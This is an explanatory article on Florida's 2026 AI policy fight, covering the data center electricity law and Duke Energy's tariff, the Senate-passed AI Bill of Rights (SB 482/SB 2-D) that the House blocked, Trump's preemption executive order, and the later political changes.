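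Avila's bill originally went beyond DeSantis's list. The Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), a version that two committees had amended, would have barred public agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements with developers about possible data centers. Any such agreement would have been void, and the agency could have been fined up to $1,000.

The final act dropped the ban. Florida already let a company considering a new site ask an economic development agency to keep its plans confidential for 12 months, with a possible extension of another 12. The act removes the extension for data centers, which halves the maximum period. A year is still long enough for a developer to choose a site and negotiate terms before the neighbors hear about it.

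The House had rewritten the bill after its members talked with the White House, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*, which cites Florida Politics. That account doesn't show which changes the White House wanted. The central electricity rule stayed in the bill, unsurprisingly, since Trump had called for the same thing in January.

Some of the changes strengthened the bill. The committee version required the commission to minimize the risk of unpaid costs "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the act forbids passing that risk to other customers at all. The act also required tariffs (utilities' official rates and terms of service) sooner, by 1 October 2026. Under the earlier text, the commission had until March 2027 to propose a rule, and utilities would have filed tariffs within 60 days of its final adoption. The drawback is that each utility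 drafts its own terms before the commission has set a common standard.

The legislature passed the bill on 13 March, the last day of the regular session, by 31 to 6 in the Senate and 92 to 16 in the House. Business groups had objected in committee that data centers would need permits that other large industrial users do not need. That complaint applies to the water rules but not the electricity rules, which treat all customers of the same size alike.

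DeSantis signed the bill on 7 May at Florida Polytechnic University in Lakeland. WUSF reported that he has called it both "watered down" and "a pretty strong first step". At the signing he said that nobody should pay "one more red cent" for electricity because of a hyperscale data center. But the act requires only that tariffs "reasonably ensure" that large customers cover their own costs, and smaller data centers can still add to everyone's bills.

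### The first test of the electricity rules

Duke Energy Florida filed its proposed tariff on 22 April, before DeSantis signed the bill. It was the first investor-owned utility to do so, according to *New state law to protect consumers from data center costs* (Payne, 2026). The commission suspended the tariff in June and held a hearing on 25 August.

Duke's plan includes several of the tools in the act. *Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff* (Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a memo by the commission's staff, describes contracts that large customers would sign, with a minimum term, a minimum monthly bill, security requirements and early termination provisions. These customers would pay a nonrefundable fee for their impact on the system and, in advance, the full estimated cost of extending service to them. But they would pay for electricity under Duke's existing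 rate schedules until its next rate case, the broad review in which the commission resets a utility's prices. Duke's current settlement runs through the end of 2027.

Most of the dispute is about those rates. Walt Trierweiler, who represents utility customers as the state's public counsel, said the proposal "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of the law (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*). The environmental group Food & Water Watch argues in a statement, *FL PSC Punts on Ratepayer Protection by Considering Duke's Data Center Loophole*, that the act requires a new rate class for data centers. The act doesn't expressly say so, but it does require each large customer to pay for the additional power generation it needs. Existing rates may not recover the cost of a plant built for one customer, as the $15 million gap in the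 invented example shows.

Duke responds that its shareholders would pay if a data center could not cover its costs, according to *Florida utility regulators will decide if Duke Energy's data center tariff protects* (Meszaros, 2026). This addresses the risk that a customer defaults, but not the risk that a customer pays on time and its bills are too low.

The act may change less for customers of Florida Power & Light, the state's largest utility. In November 2025, the commission had approved special tariffs for the utility's largest users, with long contracts and penalties for leaving early, NewsRadio 92.3 reported. Florida Power & Light's *Florida planned ahead on data centers* presents these tariffs as already putting the law's principle into practice.

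In their memo of 22 October, the commission's staff recommended changes to Duke's plan, including to its security requirement and the rules on which contract terms Duke could negotiate with individual customers. They scheduled the decision for 3 November and said the commissioners could approve the tariff as filed, reject it, or reject it and let Duke submit a modified version.

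## Why the AI bill passed the Senate and stopped in the House

SB 482 faced almost no opposition in the Senate. The Florida Senate's bill history shows that the Commerce and Tourism Committee approved it 10 to 0 on 21 January 2026, and the Appropriations Committee approved the rewritten version 18 to 0 on 18 February. On 4 March the full Senate adopted two more amendments and passed the bill 35 to 2. It reached the House the next day and stayed "in messages", the queue for bills received from the other chamber but not yet taken up. It died there when the session ended on 13 March.

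Two Republicans, Erin Grall and Don Gaetz, cast the only votes against SB 482. Grall wanted a stricter bill, at least for schools. The bill let parents opt their children out of AI teaching tools, and she tried unsuccessfully to make schools get parents' permission first, WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights' as it remains halted* (2026) reported. The clearest objection to regulating too much came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the trade groups suing over HB 3. It wrote to the Senate in January to oppose the bill, and its state policy manager said the bill would add compliance burdens "without delivering clear safety benefits".

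In the House, Republican Alex Rizo had filed a similar bill, HB 1395, on 9 January. It had to go through four committees and died in the first without a hearing (Florida Senate, 2026). Rizo said it lacked the support of Speaker Daniel Perez (Local 10, *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House*). A Florida speaker largely controls which bills get a hearing, so Perez's opposition was enough to stop the bill.

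Perez told reporters on 4 March, before the Senate voted, that the federal government should take care of AI. Senators therefore knew that a yes vote would probably change nothing, so the 35 to 2 margin may overstate how many of them wanted the bill to become law.

### What Trump's executive order could do

Perez said that the House and the White House agreed on AI. Trump had set out his position in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups. It calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard.

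Until Congress passes such a standard, the order relies on lawsuits and limits on federal funding. It gave the US attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to any money left in a federal broadband program for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could limit their discretionary grants to states that had not enacted a conflicting AI law or that agreed not to enforce one while receiving the grant. Under such a condition, Florida could have enacted SB 482 and still qualified by agreeing not to enforce it during the grant period.

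None of this voids a state law. Under the US Constitution, state law is overridden by the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress, and rules that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The task force would still have had to persuade a judge that SB 482 violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills on first day* (2026) overstates the order's effect when it describes the order as preempting most state restrictions on AI. If the order had done that, Trump would not have needed a new law from Congress.

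The order directs two of Trump's advisers to draft a federal bill that would override conflicting state laws, but not otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Those exceptions would probably have protected SB 482's companion chatbot rules for minors and its ban on contracts with Chinese AI companies. They do not mention bot notices for adults, the sale of personal data or the use of a person's likeness, although the order lets the advisers add other exceptions.

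However, the exceptions apply only to the draft bill. The sections on lawsuits and funding do not exempt child safety laws, so the task force could have sued over the parental consent rule as soon as it took effect. It might have chosen not to, since the order calls for a national framework that protects children. Florida legislators had some reason to worry about litigation and lost grants, but the order did not bar them from passing AI legislation.

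### The case for waiting for Congress

Perez said that nobody wanted to see another life lost because of AI, but that acting state by state would protect children only in some states, according to WPTV's *Not dead yet* (2026). This is a good argument for a federal law, but it justifies leaving Florida's children unprotected in the meantime only if state laws make a federal one less likely. They might well make one more likely, because companies that face many different state laws have more reason to accept a national one.

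He also questioned the state's competence with technology. In February he said he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech" and that Florida hadn't managed to get even "old-school tech" right, according to Local 10. Under SB 482, companies would have built the parental controls and state lawyers would have sued those that didn't, so the state would have run little technology itself. But writing good rules also takes technical knowledge, and the loose wording of SB 482's data clause gives his doubts some support.

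Fentrice Driskell, the leader of the House Democrats, shared part of Perez's view. She told WPTV that if each state regulated AI separately, the resulting national patchwork could stifle the technology's growth. How serious this is depends on the rule. A company could satisfy both Florida and California by following Florida's proposed schedule for reminding users that a chatbot is not human, because it required more frequent reminders. Different definitions cause more trouble, because a company would have to work out, state by state, whether its general-purpose assistant counts as a companion chatbot, and a start-up can afford fewer lawyers for that than Google can. No Democratic senator voted against the bill, so Driskell's concern did not follow party lines.

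Leek replied that Congress would not act in time. "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you," he told the Appropriations Committee in February. DeSantis went further in March, saying that "big tech won't let Congress do anything" because the companies wanted to make as much money from AI as they could, according to WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*. The record supports Leek better than DeSantis. Congress had not produced a national standard, but in 2025 it had also declined to pass the moratorium on state laws that much of the industry wanted, which the companies would presumably have got if they controlled Congress.

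In June 2026 DeSantis said that preemption without a federal framework would be an "amnesty for Big Tech". That phrase describes a bare moratorium, which would remove state rules without replacing them, better than it describes a bipartisan proposal that members of the US House put forward that month. The proposal would have combined a three-year preemption of state laws with provisions writing existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). But those programs might not give Florida parents any of the controls that SB 482 had promised.

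Perez said in April that he hoped and expected the federal government would take the lead on AI, but that if it didn't, "ultimately the state's got to do what we have to do", according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. He and Leek therefore disagreed largely about how long to wait for federal action.

### The April special session

DeSantis did not want to wait. A Florida governor can call the legislature into special session and choose its subjects, but cannot make either chamber vote. Legislators can add other subjects only if two-thirds of each chamber agree. He had already called a session for April to redraw the state's congressional districts. In a proclamation of 15 April, DeSantis (2026) added the AI Bill of Rights and "medical freedom", mainly wider exemptions from school vaccine requirements, and moved the opening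 day from 20 to 28 April.

The Senate cooperated. In a memo sent the same day, *Special Session Update and Planning*, Albritton (2026) told senators that Jason Brodeur, a Republican from Lake Mary, would file a bill identical to SB 482. Perez promised only that the House would evaluate the added subjects, according to Around Osceola's *Redistricting session delayed as DeSantis adds AI, vaccines to agenda*. Brodeur filed the bill as SB 2-D on 24 April.

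On the morning of 28 April, minutes after the session opened, Perez told the House that it would deal only with redistricting. He said that no bills on AI or vaccines had been filed before the session began, and "consequently, we will not be taking up those issues". The Senate passed SB 2-D anyway, shortly after noon, by 37 votes to 1 (Florida Senate, 2026). Gaetz switched to yes, and Grall cast the only vote against. Leek, the original sponsor, was excused and did not vote on the bill's second passage.

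Grall again argued that the bill was too weak. She said that its words did not match the rights people would actually have, and that legislators would do harm by letting Floridians believe otherwise (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). This criticism is fair to the bill's opening list of rights, which disclaims any new entitlements, but less fair to the parental controls, which put enforceable duties on companies. WLRN reported that she also objected to the lack of a right to sue. The bill did allow claims on behalf of minors against companion chatbot companies.

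SB 2-D failed in the House on 29 April, according to BillSponsor's *Florida Senate Bill 2* (2026).

### Policy or feud

Perez's procedural reason was weak. No House member had filed a bill, and DeSantis complained that not one House Republican "could even be bothered to file a bill" (Costeines (2026), in *'Political Shenanigans'*). But the text of SB 2-D had been public for four days, and the House can take up Senate bills, as it did with the data center bill in March. House members also had little reason to file their own version after Rizo's had gone nine weeks without a hearing. The lack of a House bill was probably a result of Perez's opposition rather than a cause of it.

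Perez's feud with DeSantis may also have stopped the bill. They had clashed since Perez became speaker, over issues including immigration and the state budget, and Perez wanted to show that the House was independent of the governor. Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) argues that DeSantis's power collapsed after he lost the 2024 presidential primaries to Trump, because Republican legislators could now defy him without looking disloyal to Trump's movement. DeSantis's campaign for the bill probably strained relations further. The Miami Herald reported that an hour before the session opened, he released a video calling AI billionaires "the new digital Epsteins" and asking whether legislators would vote for them or for the public.

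The House did pass the data center bill DeSantis had asked for, and in April it went ahead with his congressional map. Trump supported the map and had called for technology companies to pay for their own electricity, the central rule in the data center bill. Trump's administration had contacted Perez to discourage the AI bill, according to WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). Perez had also urged caution on AI legislation in his November 2025 memo, before Trump signed the order and DeSantis published his list.

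This suggests that Perez's doubts about state regulation and his alignment with Trump were probably enough to stop the bill even without the feud. The feud may better explain why he did not look for a compromise. The House never held a hearing on SB 482, though it could have rewritten the bill as it did the data center bill, perhaps keeping only the child safety rules, which Trump's order had said a federal law should not override.

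### What followed, to December 2026

Supporters hoped for another chance when legislators returned in May to write the state budget, but the call for that session did not include AI. Perez had said in April that he expected Congress to act soon on a proposal from Trump. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, called for solutions on AI but said that Congress would not take the lead (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. No federal preemption law appears to have passed since, which by Perez's own standard made the case for a Florida law stronger.

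Meanwhile, DeSantis's administration used powers that did not depend on the House. In August, the state bodies that govern public education from pre-kindergarten to doctoral programs were adopting policies on AI safety and classroom use, according to *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from pre-K to Ph.D* (Waagmeester, 2026). These policies partly overlap with SB 482's section on schools, but they can't replace the rest of the bill because an education board has no general authority over a company that offers chatbots to children at home.

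Attorney General James Uthmeier, whom DeSantis appointed, proposed harsher measures on 8 September. He wants criminal penalties for companies that own, control or distribute an AI product that takes part in a crime (Reynolds, 2026, *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*). A company could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor or a suspension of its business in Florida. Uthmeier was already conducting a criminal investigation into the use of ChatGPT by the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025.

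Uthmeier's plan takes up Megan Garcia's call for criminal responsibility, which DeSantis's December list had left out. That would be difficult to write into law because criminal statutes usually punish people who intended harm or ignored a known risk, and his outline did not say what a company must have known about its chatbot's behavior. The word "distribute" might also cover an app store that had no part in designing the product. He also proposed liability for chatbots that give medical advice, and said he would work with the state Board of Medicine on rules against practicing medicine without a license. That proposal resembles the restriction on AI that imitates licensed professionals, another idea from the December list that never reached SB 482.

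Legislators can consider such proposals in the regular session that opens in March 2027, under a new House speaker. Sam Garrison, a Republican from Fleming Island, replaced Perez on 17 November. In his first speech, he urged the House, which had deferred to Washington for two years, to treat the dangers of AI as urgent (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*). He also created a committee on advanced technology and digital security (The Miami Focal, 2026, *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings*).

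Garrison's speech removes the main obstacle to SB 482, but it doesn't commit him to that bill. He warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves so quickly that people could no longer understand or control them. The bill's parental consent and hourly notice requirements would do nothing to prevent this, so a House that shared his concern might write a quite different bill. The new Senate president, Jim Boyd, voted for SB 2-D in April, but he named the cost of living as a top priority.

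DeSantis leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign any new version of the bill. Republicans narrowly kept the governorship in November, but the next governor may not share DeSantis's views on AI. WLRN reported that Byron Donalds, the Republican congressman favored in April to succeed DeSantis, had received $5 million in March from one of the country's leading pro-AI political action committees.
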